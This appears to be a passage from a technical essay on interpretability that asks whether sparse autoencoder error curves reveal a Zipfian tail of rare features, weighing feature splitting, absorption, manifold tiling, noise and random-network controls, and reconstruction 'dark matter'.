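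The new latents also explain some of the smaller dictionary's error. One of them fires on the phrase "make sure", and its closest matches in the smaller dictionary have a similarity of only about 0.3. The smaller autoencoder's squared error was 3.29 on inputs where this latent fires and 2.70 elsewhere. The gap was half as big in the larger autoencoder. Leask and colleagues found a similar pattern on average across all 657 new latents. This is good evidence that the smaller dictionary was missing information rather than just representing it too coarsely.

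However, new latents account for only part of the improvement in reconstruction. Adding all 657 lowered the error by almost 10%, whereas the larger autoencoder's error is 18% lower than the smaller one's. Roughly half of the improvement therefore came from replacing old latents with refined versions. Under the simple theory that equates the loss exponent with the tail exponent, all of it would come from newly covered features. Even the 10% overstates the new latents' contribution, since adding latents also increases the number active on each token.

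We also need to know how many latents would look new by chance. When Leask and colleagues compared autoencoders of the same size, 94% of latents had a match above 0.7, so 6% would count as new, far below 43%.

The same control might fail for bigger dictionaries. *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features* (Paulo and Belrose, 2026) reports that autoencoders with 131,000 latents, trained on Llama 3 8B with only the random starting values changed, shared just 30% of their latents. If two dictionaries of equal size differ that much, a larger dictionary will contain many unfamiliar latents even if it captures no additional features. The type of autoencoder may matter. According to a blog post by EleutherAI, the research group behind the study, earlier work found ReLU autoencoders with an L1 penalty quite stable across starting values. Leask and colleagues also used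 a sparsity penalty on GPT-2. Either way, a count of new latents is hard to interpret without comparing dictionaries of the same size.

### Latents that combine common features

Some of the refinements in the GPT-2 dictionaries resembled several latents in the smaller dictionary, which doesn't fit the idea of one feature splitting into pieces. Leask and colleagues explain this with an imaginary network that represents three colours and three shapes. A small dictionary has six latents, one for each colour and each shape, and uses two of them to represent a blue square. A larger dictionary can have nine latents, one for each combination, and uses only one for the blue square.

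This also affects the error curve. Suppose only one latent may be active (k = 1), and colour and shape are perpendicular directions of equal strength. The six-latent dictionary can reconstruct either the blue or the square, so it misses half of the activation's squared length. Growing the dictionary to nine latents reduces the error to zero, although the network still has exactly six features.

Combinations of features also look rare. If two features are independent and each occurs on 1% of tokens, they occur together on 1 in 10,000 tokens. A latent for the pair would therefore fire a hundred times less often than a latent for either feature.

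To find out how common such combinations are, Leask and colleagues trained a second autoencoder, which they call a meta-SAE, on the 49,152 latent directions from one of the GPT-2 dictionaries. It learned to rebuild each direction from about four of its 2,304 "meta-latents". The latent for Albert Einstein decomposed into meta-latents for scientists, famous people, Germany, astronomy, electricity and words that start with a capital E. The one for rugby combined meta-latents for sports, words starting with R, and references to Ireland, among others.

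These decompositions explained 55% of the variance in the latents' directions. For comparison, the best four of 2,304 random directions would explain about 5% of a random direction in a 768-dimensional space. GPT-4o-mini also used descriptions of the meta-latents in a decomposition to pick the original latent from five candidates. It was right 73% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing. The meta-latents closely resembled the latents of small autoencoders trained on GPT-2 directly, so latents in the large dictionary are partly combinations of latents that a small dictionary already has.

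But 45% of the variance is left unexplained. Some of it could be a component specific to Einstein, in which case Einstein is a rare feature that overlaps with several common ones. The result shows that a rare latent needn't be a rare feature of its own, but it doesn't rule out that some are.

It also exposes a weakness in stitching, which can count a combination of existing directions as new. A latent that combines two perpendicular directions equally has a similarity of 0.71 with each, just above the threshold for a refinement. One that combines three equally has a similarity of 0.58 with each, so it would count as new. Adding such a latent should usually raise the error, because it overlaps with what the smaller dictionary already represents. The new latents tended to lower the error, so probably only a minority are combinations of this kind.

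### Absorption

When a feature splits, the resulting latents still fire on the inputs that match their descriptions. *A is for Absorption* (Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues, 2024) describes a less visible problem, in which a general latent stops firing on inputs where a more specific latent represents the general feature in its place.

The main example comes from an autoencoder with about 16,000 latents on Gemma 2 2B. One latent appears to detect tokens that start with S, and is fairly accurate. But it does not fire on the token "short", although the model can identify the word's first letter. Instead, a latent that responds to various spellings of "short" fires. Its direction is only slightly aligned with the "starts with S" direction, about a fifth as much as the first latent's, but it fires about five times as strongly, so it supplies a similar amount of the S information.

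Chanin and colleagues confirmed this by intervening on the model as it named the first letter of "short". Switching off the "short" latent affected the answer much more than switching off any other latent. After they removed the "starts with S" component from that latent's direction, switching it off no longer had a significant effect.

They then reproduced the problem with four artificial features, all of strength 1 and perpendicular to each other. One feature, the parent, occurred on 25% of examples, and another, the child, on 5%. The autoencoder recovered all four perfectly when they were independent. They then made the child occur only with its parent. The parent's latent now fired only when the child was absent, and the child's latent pointed along the sum of the two features' directions.

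The sparsity penalty causes this. Without absorption, an example that contains both features needs two latents at strength 1, for an L1 penalty proportional to 2. With absorption it needs one latent at strength √2, or about 1.41, and the reconstruction is equally good. We can't detect the change from the error, but it does alter the quantities that researchers use to estimate a tail:

| | True frequency | Latent's firing rate | True importance | Latent's importance |
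|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parent | 25% | 20% | 0.25 | 0.20 |
| Child | 5% | 5% | 0.05 | 0.10 |

Neither latent's firing rate gives the parent's frequency. The parent is five times as common as the child, but its latent fires only four times as often. The ratio of their importance shrinks even more, from fivefold to twofold, because the child's latent now represents both directions. In this example, absorption shifts importance from the common feature to the rare one, which flattens the ranking and would lower an estimate of s.

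More generally, a latent's firing rate depends on its precision, the share of its firings on which the feature is present, as well as on its sensitivity:

firing rate = feature frequency × sensitivity / precision

The parent's latent has a sensitivity of 80% and a precision of 100%, so it fires on 0.25 × 0.8 = 20% of examples. Chanin and colleagues found that in Gemma Scope, very sparse autoencoders tend to have first-letter latents with high precision and low sensitivity, while less sparse ones tend to show the reverse. The same feature could therefore look too rare in one autoencoder and too common in another only because their sparsity differs.

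Absorption occurred in every language-model autoencoder tested, including hundreds of public ones, and it was more frequent in wider and sparser dictionaries. This complicates comparisons across dictionary sizes, because a common feature's latent can fire less often as the dictionary grows even though the feature stays just as common. The measure used probably understates how often absorption occurs, because it counts only cases in which the main latent doesn't fire at all and a single other latent dominates.

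A narrow latent does not always stop a general one from firing. O'Neill and colleagues distinguish splitting, which they trace across dictionaries of different sizes, from "feature families" within a single dictionary, where a broad parent latent exists alongside several sparser children. In a family, the parent can keep its correct firing rate, while the children lengthen the rare end of the frequency distribution.

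### Nested dictionaries

The most prominent attempt to prevent absorption is the Matryoshka autoencoder. Training scores several reconstructions at once: one from the first group of latents, one from the first two groups, and so on up to the whole dictionary. Suppose the "starts with S" latent is in the first group and the "short" latent is in a later one. If the "starts with S" latent did not activate on "short", the first group's reconstruction would lack the S direction on that token, and its error would rise. The early latents therefore have to remain general.

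*Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) tested a nested autoencoder on artificial data whose features form a tree, where each child can occur only if its parent does. The nested autoencoder recovered the true features, while in an ordinary one with the correct number of latents, the parents' latents stayed inactive when their children were active. According to *Attribution-Guided Distillation of Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (2025), nested dictionaries on Gemma 2 2B substantially reduce absorption, splitting and the combining of features compared with other designs, but don't eliminate them. *Monosemanticity in Recommender Systems* (2026) describes the loss of reconstruction quality as minor.

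In *C²R*, Jin, Wang and colleagues attribute both splitting and absorption to training that optimises each sample separately, so nothing forces the autoencoder to assign a feature to the same latent every time. They add a training term that encourages consistency across samples.

If these methods work, they make the firing rates of general latents more trustworthy, but they help less with latents that rarely fire. If a nested dictionary has a general base64 latent in its first group and latents for base64 letters and digits in a later one, we still wouldn't know whether the narrower latents match separate features. The researcher also chooses the group sizes, which determine how many latents have to be general.

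### A test with a known answer

In *Superposition as Lossy Compression*, Bereska, Tzifa-Kratira and colleagues (2025) tested autoencoders on a network trained on tasks simple enough to limit the number of meaningful features. The network had 64 hidden neurons and learned three parity tasks, each of which required it to determine whether the number of ones among four bits was odd or even. They trained autoencoders with 32 to 1,024 latents on the hidden neurons' activations, using L1 penalties of different strengths.

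They didn't count latents directly. They calculated each latent's share p_i of the total activation and converted the shares into a number of effective features:

F = exp(−Σ p_i ln p_i)

If 20 latents have equal shares of the activation, F is 20. If a few latents account for nearly all of it, F is close to the number of those few, however many others there are.

With an L1 coefficient of 0.1 or more, the number of effective features, F, levelled off as the dictionary grew, though at 10 the penalty suppressed the features altogether. With a coefficient of 0.01, F kept rising over the whole range, which Bereska and colleagues attribute to splitting. F can therefore keep growing even when the network has only a limited number of features to find.

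The plateau is encouraging because this measure would detect repeated splitting. In the earlier example, F would rise from 1 to about 450 if all 1,024 latents fired with equal strength. F is much less sensitive to rare latents. If 20 equal latents are joined by 500 rare ones that together make up 1% of the activation, F rises only from 20 to about 22. The curve could therefore look flat even if the dictionary had gained hundreds of rare latents, whether spurious or real.

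This result is also hard to reconcile with those of Chanin and colleagues, who found more splitting and absorption in sparser autoencoders, because here a weak penalty caused the splitting. Among other differences between the setups, Bereska and colleagues used the same weights for the encoder and decoder, which they say can prevent absorption, and parity tasks may not have the nested features that cause it. So we can't assume that a stronger penalty would stop splitting in a language model's autoencoder.

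We also can't use a plateau in the number of effective features to choose the right penalty for a language model. If that number keeps rising, the penalty may be too weak, or the model may have a long tail of features that the dictionary is still finding. We could distinguish these cases in the parity test only because the task limited the number of features.

The best candidates for rare features are latents that point in a new direction, reduce the error where they fire, and reappear when researchers retrain the autoencoder from different starting values. The "make sure" latent meets at least the first two criteria. But the latents in its dictionary fire on 2.6% of tokens on average, and even in the largest dictionary Leask and colleagues trained, the average is about 1 in 2,200 tokens. The threshold frequencies in the Claude 3 Sonnet study were hundreds of times lower, and at those frequencies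 we don't know what fraction of latents are new, split or combined.

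## Could geometry or noise produce the power law without a Zipfian tail?

A larger dictionary can also use its extra latents to cover one continuous feature more finely. The error then keeps falling even though the autoencoder finds no new features, and the decline can follow a power law even in a network with no rare features. Random noise, which has no features, produces a shallow power law too. Before we infer a tail exponent from an error curve, we need to know how much of the slope could come from these two sources.

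### Covering a circle

Some features may need more than one dimension. For example, a network could represent the time of day as a point on a circle, so that 23:59 sits next to 00:00. Researchers call a multidimensional feature a feature manifold when its possible values form a smooth shape like this.

Michaud and colleagues trained ReLU autoencoders with an L1 penalty on points from a single circle of radius 1. Four latents that point up, down, left and right can reconstruct every point, using at most two at a time. Yet the total loss kept falling as the dictionary grew, and levelled off only once it had dozens of latents. Larger dictionaries spread their latents around the circle, each active on a narrower arc.

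This helps because it lowers the sparsity penalty. A point halfway between "up" and "right" needs both latents at strength 0.71, for a total penalty of 1.41λ, while a single latent pointing straight at it has a penalty of only λ. If the autoencoder can use only one latent at a time, extra latents also improve the reconstruction, because the nearest one points closer to the target. For evenly spaced latents, the averages are as follows.

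| Latents on the circle | Penalty for exact reconstruction, in units of λ | Squared error with one active latent |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1.27 | 0.18 |
| 8 | 1.05 | 0.050 |
| 24 | 1.01 | 0.006 |

Doubling the number of latents halves the gaps between them, and the squared error scales with the square of the gap, so the last column falls roughly as n^(−2). On a surface with D dimensions, halving the gaps takes 2^D times as many latents, so the error falls only as n^(−2/D). The tiling exponent, β = 2/D, is 2 for a circle but only 0.1 for a 20-dimensional surface, so a huge number of latents can go to such a surface while its error declines slowly.

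Like splitting, covering a manifold adds rarer latents to the firing-rate ranking. If 24 latents cover a feature and one is active at a time, each fires on about a twenty-fourth of the feature's occurrences.

### Dividing the dictionary among features

The more of its n latents an autoencoder uses to cover common manifolds finely, the fewer it has left for rarer features. Michaud and colleagues analyse this trade-off with a model that Brill (2024) proposed in *Neural Scaling Laws Rooted in the Data Distribution* for networks that learn many separate tasks, each on its own manifold.

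Feature i has frequency p_i = C × i^(−(1+α)), and the autoencoder spends n_i latents on it. The model assumes that error on every feature falls with the same tiling exponent, so the best dictionary minimises

error = Σ p_i × n_i^(−β), with Σ n_i = n

A feature without any latents contributes its full frequency, p_i. We can find the minimum in three steps.

1. One more latent on feature i lowers the error by about β × p_i × n_i^(−(1+β)). In the best allocation this gain is the same for every covered feature, since otherwise moving a latent would help. It follows that n_i = κ × i^(−γ), where γ = (1+α)/(1+β) and κ is a constant.
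2. Coverage stops at the rank m where a feature would get just one latent, so κ = m^γ. The dictionary has then discovered m features.
3. Substituting these values gives an error of C × n × m^(−(1+α)) on the covered features and about C × m^(−α) / α on the rest.

The total is therefore

error ≈ C × m^(−α) × (n/m + 1/α)

What remains is how m grows with n, and this depends on whether α or β is smaller.

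**If α is below β**, γ is less than 1. The shares i^(−γ) then shrink so slowly that their sum up to rank m keeps growing, approximately as m^(1−γ)/(1−γ). Multiplying by κ gives n ≈ m/(1−γ), so the number of features discovered grows in proportion to dictionary size. The error therefore falls as n^(−α), as it does when every feature is a single direction.

**If β is below α**, γ is more than 1, and the sum of the shares approaches a constant, Z. The most common features now take fixed fractions of the dictionary however large it gets. Since κ = n/Z, the number of discoveries grows only as

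m ∝ n^((1+β)/(1+α))

The error on the covered features falls as n^(−β), more slowly than the error on the undiscovered ones, so for large n the tiling exponent determines the slope.

A million latents discover about 610,000 features when α = 0.16 and the features are shaped like circles (β = 2), but only about 7,500 when α = 0.5 and β = 0.05. In the second case, the most common feature alone takes up 35% of the latents.

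### The measured exponent is the smaller of two numbers

In this model, the loss exponent for a large dictionary is the smaller of α and β. The exponent of 0.16 for GPT-4 would therefore mean that α is at least 0.16. The error curve would have the same slope whether α was 0.16, 0.5 or 2.

The concept-frequency study of Claude 3 Sonnet has the same limitation. In the allocation model, the frequency of the rarest discovered feature is proportional to n^(−(1+min(α, β))). A frequency threshold that falls roughly as 1/n therefore shows only that the smaller exponent is close to zero. If that exponent is β, the study provides almost no evidence about the tail.

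Even the lower bound assumes that a Zipfian tail exists. Suppose a network has only ten features, all equally common and all manifolds with the same β. The best dictionary of n latents gives each feature n/10, and the error falls as n^(−β). So geometry can produce an exact power law without any rare features.

Brill also proposes a reason for the tail, treating data points as sites on a lattice where neighbouring sites are linked at random if they require the same behaviour. At a critical density of links, the sizes of the linked clusters follow Zipf's law with s = 2, which makes α equal to 1. Above that density, one giant cluster dominates, and the exponent depends on the cluster's dimension. These clusters are tasks in the data, not features in a network's activations. But if features also had α = 1, the much smaller exponents measured for autoencoders would have to come from something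 else, such as tiling.

### A single manifold can absorb most of the dictionary

This can matter even if only one feature is a manifold. Michaud and colleagues simulated a case in which the most common feature is a manifold and each of the others is a single direction that one latent captures completely. With α = 0.5 and β much smaller than α, a simulated autoencoder with 100 million latents discovered only 3 million features.

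We can reproduce this result with β = 0.05. At the best allocation, the last latent on the manifold and the last newly discovered feature must lower the error equally:

0.05 × n₁^(−1.05) = i^(−1.5)

If the manifold takes n₁ = 97 million latents, the left side is about 2 × 10^(−10), and i is about 2.9 million. Those 97 million latents lower the error on the manifold by only 60%. The remaining error is over 300 times the total error from all the undiscovered features, so the slope of the error curve would be almost exactly 0.05 and would contain practically no information about the tail.

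### Do real autoencoders tile manifolds?

To find plausible values of β, Michaud and colleagues trained autoencoders on artificial manifolds, one at a time. On higher-dimensional hollow spheres, where every point is the same distance from the centre, the loss kept falling up to at least 10,000 latents. Between 100 and 10,000 latents, β was roughly 0.05 for spheres in 6 to 8 dimensions. This is below 0.07, the smallest value of α they consider plausible, so features like these would put autoencoders in the regime where discoveries lag.

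But that 0.05 describes the total loss, most of which was the sparsity penalty. At their λ of 0.1, even a latent pointing exactly at its target leaves a loss of 0.0975, of which 0.095 is penalty. The GPT-4 curves measure only squared error and come from TopK autoencoders, so we can't compare their exponents directly with this one. If we could, β = 0.05 would be too small to explain them, because the observed exponent can't exceed either α or β.

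When the points also varied in distance from the centre, between 0.5 and 2, the loss instead stopped improving at about twice as many latents as the manifold had dimensions, enough for one latent in each direction along each axis. A 7-dimensional feature would take about 14 latents, a tiny share of a large dictionary. Features that vary in intensity are probably more realistic, and Michaud and colleagues consider this the strongest argument against the idea that manifolds seriously disrupt scaling.

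The change is probably because a latent in these autoencoders fires only when its reading exceeds a fixed threshold. Suppose a latent fires within 15 degrees of its direction for points at distance 1. With the same threshold, it fires within 61 degrees at distance 2 and not at all at distance 0.5, so it can't reliably cover a narrow patch. JumpReLU autoencoders have the same problem because their thresholds are also fixed, and they too stopped improving early.

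TopK, by contrast, compares latents with each other, and the latent pointing closest to the target is selected at any distance. A TopK autoencoder might therefore keep tiling a manifold whose intensity varies, particularly if using one latent for that feature frees another for something else. Michaud and colleagues tested only ReLU and JumpReLU, not TopK, the type behind the best-known scaling curves. They also mention that a low-dimensional manifold could ripple through many other dimensions, which might let autoencoders use more latents on it.

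Michaud and colleagues also looked for signs of tiling in Gemma Scope. If many latents cover one small manifold, their directions should be close together. At layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B, latents were more similar to their nearest neighbours than random directions would be, but few were nearly identical. Some dictionaries had between 10 and 100 latents with a cosine similarity above 0.97 to another latent. In the dictionary they examined more closely, which had 262,000 latents, the near-duplicates of these latents were dead and had never fired in over 250 million tokens. Many of the surviving latents respond to single digits or letters. Michaud and colleagues wonder whether the autoencoder began to tile a manifold there before some of the latents died.

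This is good evidence against fine tiling of circles, because 100 latents spread around a circle would each have a similarity of 0.998 with their neighbours. It is much weaker evidence against tiling of higher-dimensional manifolds, where latents can be farther apart. If 10,000 latents were spread evenly over a sphere in 8 dimensions, nearest neighbours would have a similarity of only about 0.8, and a million latents would raise it to about 0.95. The manifolds that could absorb the most latents are therefore the hardest to detect this way.

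In autoencoders trained on the image model Inception-v1, a meaningful fraction of latents did have a very close neighbour. But tiling may not be the cause, because these autoencoders used an L1 penalty, which does little to discourage exact duplicates.

Michaud and colleagues say they "do not resolve" which regime real autoencoders are in, because nobody knows the true feature frequencies or the shapes of the manifolds. This seems right. The experiments with varying intensity favour the regime in which the exponent equals α, but only if real features resemble the artificial ones and TopK autoencoders behave like the ones tested.

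### Geometry and the slope across layers

Zaher and colleagues measured the geometry of real activations and checked whether it predicts how fast the error falls. They used their 844 Gemma Scope autoencoders, which cover all 26 layers of Gemma 2 2B and all 42 layers of Gemma 2 9B.

For each layer, they calculated the slope of the error curve at k = 50 without a floor. They then estimated the geometry from a separate sample of text. Two of their measures matter most here:

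- Intrinsic dimension is the number of directions in which an activation can vary locally. They estimated it from the distances between each activation and its two nearest neighbours.
- Curvature measures how far the activations depart from a flat surface. They found the main directions of variation among an activation's neighbours and checked how much more variance lay outside those directions when they expanded the neighbourhood from 30 neighbours to 200.

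Error fell more slowly at layers with higher curvature and intrinsic dimension. Curvature alone explained 98% of the variation in slope across layers in the 2B model and 93% in the 9B model. A formula fitted to curvature in the 2B model explained 92% of the variation in slope in the 9B model.

Many things change gradually from layer to layer, though, so a smooth curve in depth might predict the slopes equally well. To test this, Zaher and colleagues held out blocks of adjacent layers, plus the layer on each side, and predicted the slopes of the held-out layers. They used a slightly different version of the slope for this comparison. The table gives R², where a negative value means the prediction was worse than guessing the average.

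| Predictor | 2B, fitted | 2B, held out | 9B, fitted | 9B, held out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cubic curve in depth | 0.93 | −0.29 | 0.97 | 0.18 |
| Intrinsic dimension | 0.81 | 0.28 | 0.88 | 0.39 |
| Curvature | 0.96 | 0.59 | 0.95 | 0.78 |
| Intrinsic dimension and curvature | 0.96 | 0.83 | 0.98 | 0.96 |

The held-out results make it unlikely that geometry is just a stand-in for depth. The comparison somewhat favors geometry, though, because Zaher and colleagues could measure geometry at the held-out layers but had to extrapolate the depth curves to them. When they fitted a more flexible depth curve to all the layers, geometry did not predict the small remaining variation.

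To separate the effects of dimension and curvature, they also built 150 artificial manifolds in a 128-dimensional space. Intrinsic dimension ranged from 4 to 16, curvature varied independently, and 13 of the manifolds were exactly flat. On each manifold, they trained TopK autoencoders with k = 32 and 256 to 4,096 latents, using the same stopping rule.

They analysed the 113 curved manifolds with at least 7 dimensions. With fewer dimensions, 32 active latents are enough to span both the surface and the directions in which it bends (27 directions in total for a 6-dimensional surface, compared with 35 for a 7-dimensional one). Intrinsic dimension explained 82% of the variation in slope, and curvature explained 9%. Curvature explained more of the variation in the largest dictionary's error (51%, compared with 23% for dimension). The autoencoders reconstructed the flat manifolds almost perfectly.

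This is the clearest demonstration that geometry can make error fall gradually with dictionary size, since none of these datasets contains a list of features, rare or common. It doesn't demonstrate a power law, because the dictionaries span only a factor of 16, and Zaher and colleagues summarised each curve by a single slope without testing whether the curve was straight.

Geometry could plausibly also produce slopes of the right size. For networks that approximate a smooth function with flat pieces, Brill's theory gives an exponent of 4/D, where D is the intrinsic dimension. The Gemma layers with more than two dictionary sizes have intrinsic dimensions of about 15 to 26, which would give exponents of 0.15 to 0.27. At the three such layers in the 2B model, the exponents fitted without a floor are close to this range (0.12 to 0.23), but those fitted with a floor are well above it. The formula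 wasn't designed for autoencoders, so this is only a rough check.

### Why the correlation doesn't settle the cause

The biggest limitation of the Gemma results is that the slope at most layers comes from only two dictionary sizes (16,000 and 65,000 latents for the 2B model, and 16,000 and 128,000 for the 9B model), so a shallow slope could mean either a small exponent or a high floor.

At the three 2B layers with more sizes, it mostly meant a high floor. As curvature rose, the slope without a floor roughly halved, but the exponent with a floor hardly changed. So curvature seems to predict where the error levels off more than how fast the rest of it falls. (Whether curvature explains the leftover error is a separate issue.)

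Undertraining of the larger Gemma Scope dictionaries could also contribute to the pattern if its effect differs between layers. At the first layer of the 9B model, the larger dictionary even had a higher error than the smaller one.

The direction of causation is uncertain too, because a layer with many sparse features could look curved even if every feature were a straight line. Nearby activations probably share most of their active features. A wider neighbourhood includes activations with other features, each of which adds variance in a new direction, and this would raise the measured curvature. A layer with a heavy Zipfian tail might therefore have high measured curvature and a shallow error curve, with the tail causing both. The artificial manifolds can't rule this out, since they have no sparse features. A useful control would be to run the same estimators on artificial activations made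 only of straight features with known frequencies.

### Pure noise also gives a power law

Gao and colleagues trained autoencoders on random 768-dimensional Gaussian vectors, the same size as GPT-2 small's activations. With k = 32, the error on this noise followed a power law with an exponent of 0.04, compared with about 0.26 for GPT-2 small. A dictionary ten times as large therefore reduces the error by about 9% on noise and 45% on GPT-2 small.

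A sparse autoencoder's error falls as its dictionary grows, even on random noise, because a larger dictionary is more likely to include a direction that happens to match the input. With 1,000 random directions in 768 dimensions, the best match explains about 1.4% of a random vector's squared length on average, and with a million it explains about 3.1%. The autoencoder adds up 32 such matches, and the slow improvement can look like a power law over a limited range of dictionary sizes.

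So a power law alone is not evidence of features, let alone of features with Zipfian frequencies. The size of the exponent is more informative. GPT-2 small's exponent is more than six times the value for noise, so its activations have a lot of structure that a dictionary can exploit. That structure could still consist of manifolds, because the comparison rules out only pure noise.

Real activations may also be partly noise. Gao and colleagues suspect that activations contain a spectrum of components, from highly structured to almost random, and that error falls more slowly on the less structured ones. A noisy component would look much like a floor, since with an exponent of 0.04 its error falls by only 13% when the dictionary grows 32-fold.

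This could bias estimates of the tail. Suppose that the floor of about 0.20 in the GPT-4 law at k = 32 is really noise and falls slowly, with an exponent of 0.04. To match the total error and its slope at a million latents, the rest would need an exponent of only about 0.11, not 0.16. The fitted exponent would then be too high, so it would no longer be a safe lower bound on α. (The 0.04 is only illustrative here, because it should be smaller for activations with more dimensions.)

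### Networks that have learned nothing

Gaussian noise is a weak control because it lacks even the structure of the text that a model reads. A stronger control is a network with random weights, which processes real text but hasn't learned anything from it.

Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, trained TopK autoencoders with k = 32 on Pythia, a family of open language models, at sizes from 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. They used the trained models and several randomised versions. Some of these had the weights from before training, while others had new random weights on the same scale as the trained ones. As a further control, they ran the trained model but replaced each token's input vector with fresh Gaussian noise every time the token appeared.

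In many settings, the autoencoders explained about as much of the variance for the randomised models as for the trained ones. Another language model could also describe about as accurately when their latents fired, though the gap in accuracy was wider for the smallest models. Results for the control with noisy inputs were often far worse.

Latents in the randomised models tended to fire on one token or a few. For example, one latent in the untrained 6.9-billion-parameter model fired on the word "papers", and another on "trainers". In the trained models, latents in later layers responded to a wider range of tokens, and some of these latents still followed a pattern that the describing model could explain. Heap and colleagues therefore claim only that the usual scores are poor at detecting what a trained model has learned, not that autoencoders miss it.

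These results matter for the Zipfian assumption because words already follow Zipf's law. A latent that fires only on "papers" fires as often as that word appears. If most latents in a random network match single tokens, their firing rates should be roughly Zipfian, and the error curve should reflect word frequencies. A trained model's autoencoder could likewise have a real Zipfian tail that comes partly from the text rather than from anything the model learned, and such a tail would tell us little about learned features.

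A random network can also make its inputs look sparser than they are. Heap and colleagues passed word vectors through a small network with random weights and trained autoencoders on the inputs and the outputs. The autoencoders trained on the outputs achieved a better trade-off between sparsity and explained variance. The same happened when the inputs were Gaussian noise, so some of the apparent sparsity can come from the network's architecture.

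We don't yet know whether random networks have the same scaling exponents as trained ones. Heap and colleagues varied the dictionary size eightfold on the 160-million-parameter model and found that the scores were stable, but they did not fit an error curve. Two networks can have similar explained variance at one dictionary size and still have quite different slopes. A straightforward test would be to train autoencoders of many sizes to convergence on a trained model and on its randomised versions, then compare the exponents and floors. If the curves matched, an error curve from a trained model could not be evidence about the frequencies of learned features. If the trained model had a clearly different exponent, the difference would have to come from training, although it could still be due to manifolds instead of rare features.

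## What does the remaining error say about undiscovered rare features?

Autoencoders with millions of latents still leave part of each activation unexplained. The size of this error doesn't show how many rare features remain undiscovered, because a model could have an enormous number of them that add almost nothing to the error, and the error could be large even with no features left to find. The error and the undiscovered features are easy to confuse, partly because researchers call both dark matter.

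### Two meanings of dark matter

In Anthropic's July 2024 updates, Chris Olah used the example of San Francisco coffee shops to argue that some features are too rare to extract, and he called these features "dark matter". He described them as "less important, since they're uncommon". Other researchers use "dark matter" to mean the activation variance that an autoencoder fails to reconstruct.

The leftover variance limits how many rare features there can be at a given frequency, but it doesn't determine the actual number. All three dictionaries for Claude 3 Sonnet explained at least 65% of the variance, leaving at most 35%. Suppose that 32 equally strong features are active on an average token. Then at most about 11 of them are undiscovered. If there are 1.3 billion undiscovered features, as Olah's argument implies, each occurs on average at most once in about 120 million tokens. They could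 also be much rarer. If each occurred once in 10 billion tokens, all 1.3 billion together would account for only 0.4% of the variance.

The percentage of variance left unexplained also depends on how much of the total is easy to reconstruct. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (Delisle and Tan, 2026) studies models in which a few activation values are extremely large. In the middle layers of these models, 70 to 99.9% of the variance lies along a single direction, which autoencoders reconstruct almost perfectly. If that direction has a share w of the variance, the unexplained fraction of the remaining variance is about 1/(1 − w) times the reported fraction. The paper's autoencoders for Qwen-2.5-7B explained 99.96% of the total variance but left 33% of the rest unexplained.

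This correction multiplies the whole error curve by a constant, so it changes the floor but not the loss exponent. It matters less for the GPT-4 curves, because Gao and colleagues rescaled every activation to the same length. Delisle and Tan also removed the dominant direction before training and added it back afterwards. For Qwen, this cut the error on the other directions by about a third, with the same number of active latents. So that part of the error came from the difficulty of training around the dominant direction, not from rare features.

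Low variance also doesn't imply a small effect on the model. When Gao and colleagues replaced GPT-4's activations with reconstructions from their 16-million-latent autoencoder, GPT-4's predictions became as poor as those of a model trained with 10% of the compute. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* lists two other quantities called dark matter. One is the share of influence on a model's output that passes through reconstruction errors, which was 39% in one 18-layer model. The other is the share of prompts for which researchers couldn't find a satisfying explanation. Neither can be converted into a share of variance or a number of features.

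### Why the error might level off

The remaining error can look constant at every dictionary size anyone could train, even if it would eventually reach zero. Gao and colleagues expected no floor because a large enough dictionary can reconstruct anything, but the required size can be impractically large. For example, an autoencoder that reconstructs 768-dimensional random noise by picking the best-matching latent 32 times in a row would need roughly 10^25 random directions to get the error down to 1%.

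The poorly structured components that Gao and colleagues suspect would therefore look like a floor, but there are other candidates. Manifolds whose points vary in intensity could add a constant to the error at large dictionary sizes, since Michaud and colleagues found that the loss on them stops improving early. (Their loss included a sparsity penalty, so it is unclear how much of that constant would be reconstruction error.)

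The limit on active latents could also contribute to the remaining error. Gao and colleagues found that tokens later in a text are harder to reconstruct, and they suggest that more features are active there. But the limit is probably not the main cause of the fitted floor for GPT-4, because the floor only falls from 0.22 to 0.18 when the limit (k) rises from 8 to 128.

### Splitting the error into parts

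*Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders* (Engels, Smith and Tegmark, 2024) investigates what the error contains by testing how much of it a linear function of the original activation can predict.

The two-dimensional example from the beginning shows why this is informative. If the dictionary has no latent along (0, 1), the error is always the second coordinate of the activation, and a fixed matrix can predict it exactly. If the dictionary has latents along both axes but can use only one at a time, the error on the activation (3, 1) is still (0, 1), but the errors on (3, 0) and (0, 3) are both zero. A matrix that gives zero for those two gives zero for everything, so it can't predict the error on (3, 1). Error from missing directions therefore tends to be linearly predictable, unlike error from mistakes on directions the dictionary already has.

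Engels and colleagues used public autoencoders for Gemma 2 2B, Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3.1 8B. They collected about 247,000 activations from 300 texts, fitted their formulas to 150,000 of them and tested on the rest. With x as the activation, x̂ as the reconstruction and e = x − x̂ as the error, they made three measurements:

1. They fitted a vector a so that a·x predicts the squared length of e.
2. They fitted a matrix B so that Bx predicts e itself.
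3. They added Bx to the reconstruction and measured how much of the variance in x was still unexplained. They call this the nonlinear error.

"Decomposing the Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders" reports in its summary that over 90% of the error's norm and about half of the error vector can be linearly predicted from the model's activations. In the full results, linear predictions explained 70 to 95% of the variation in the error's squared length and 15 to 72% of the error vector, with the lower values for wider and less sparse autoencoders. The length result is less informative than it sounds, because we can know which tokens have large errors without knowing what those errors consist of.

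At layer 20 of the 9B model, with about 60 active latents, the nonlinear error stayed roughly constant as the dictionary grew. They found the same at layer 12 of the 2B model. The total error fell, and *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* gives the fitted curve for layer 20 as

error(n) = 0.186 + 2.708 × n^(−0.317)

Part of the error shrinks as the dictionary size n grows. Engels and colleagues attribute this part to absent features, which a larger dictionary would learn. The gap between the fitted floor and the nonlinear error is a third part, which is linearly predictable but doesn't shrink as n grows.

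We can estimate the sizes of these parts, since the linear and nonlinear errors were about equal for the dictionary with 16,000 latents.

| Part of the error, as a share of activation variance | 16,000 latents | 1 million latents |
|---|---|---|
| Absent features | 0.12 | 0.03 |
| Other linearly predictable error | 0.03 | 0.03 |
| Nonlinear error | 0.16 | 0.16 |
| Total | 0.31 | 0.22 |

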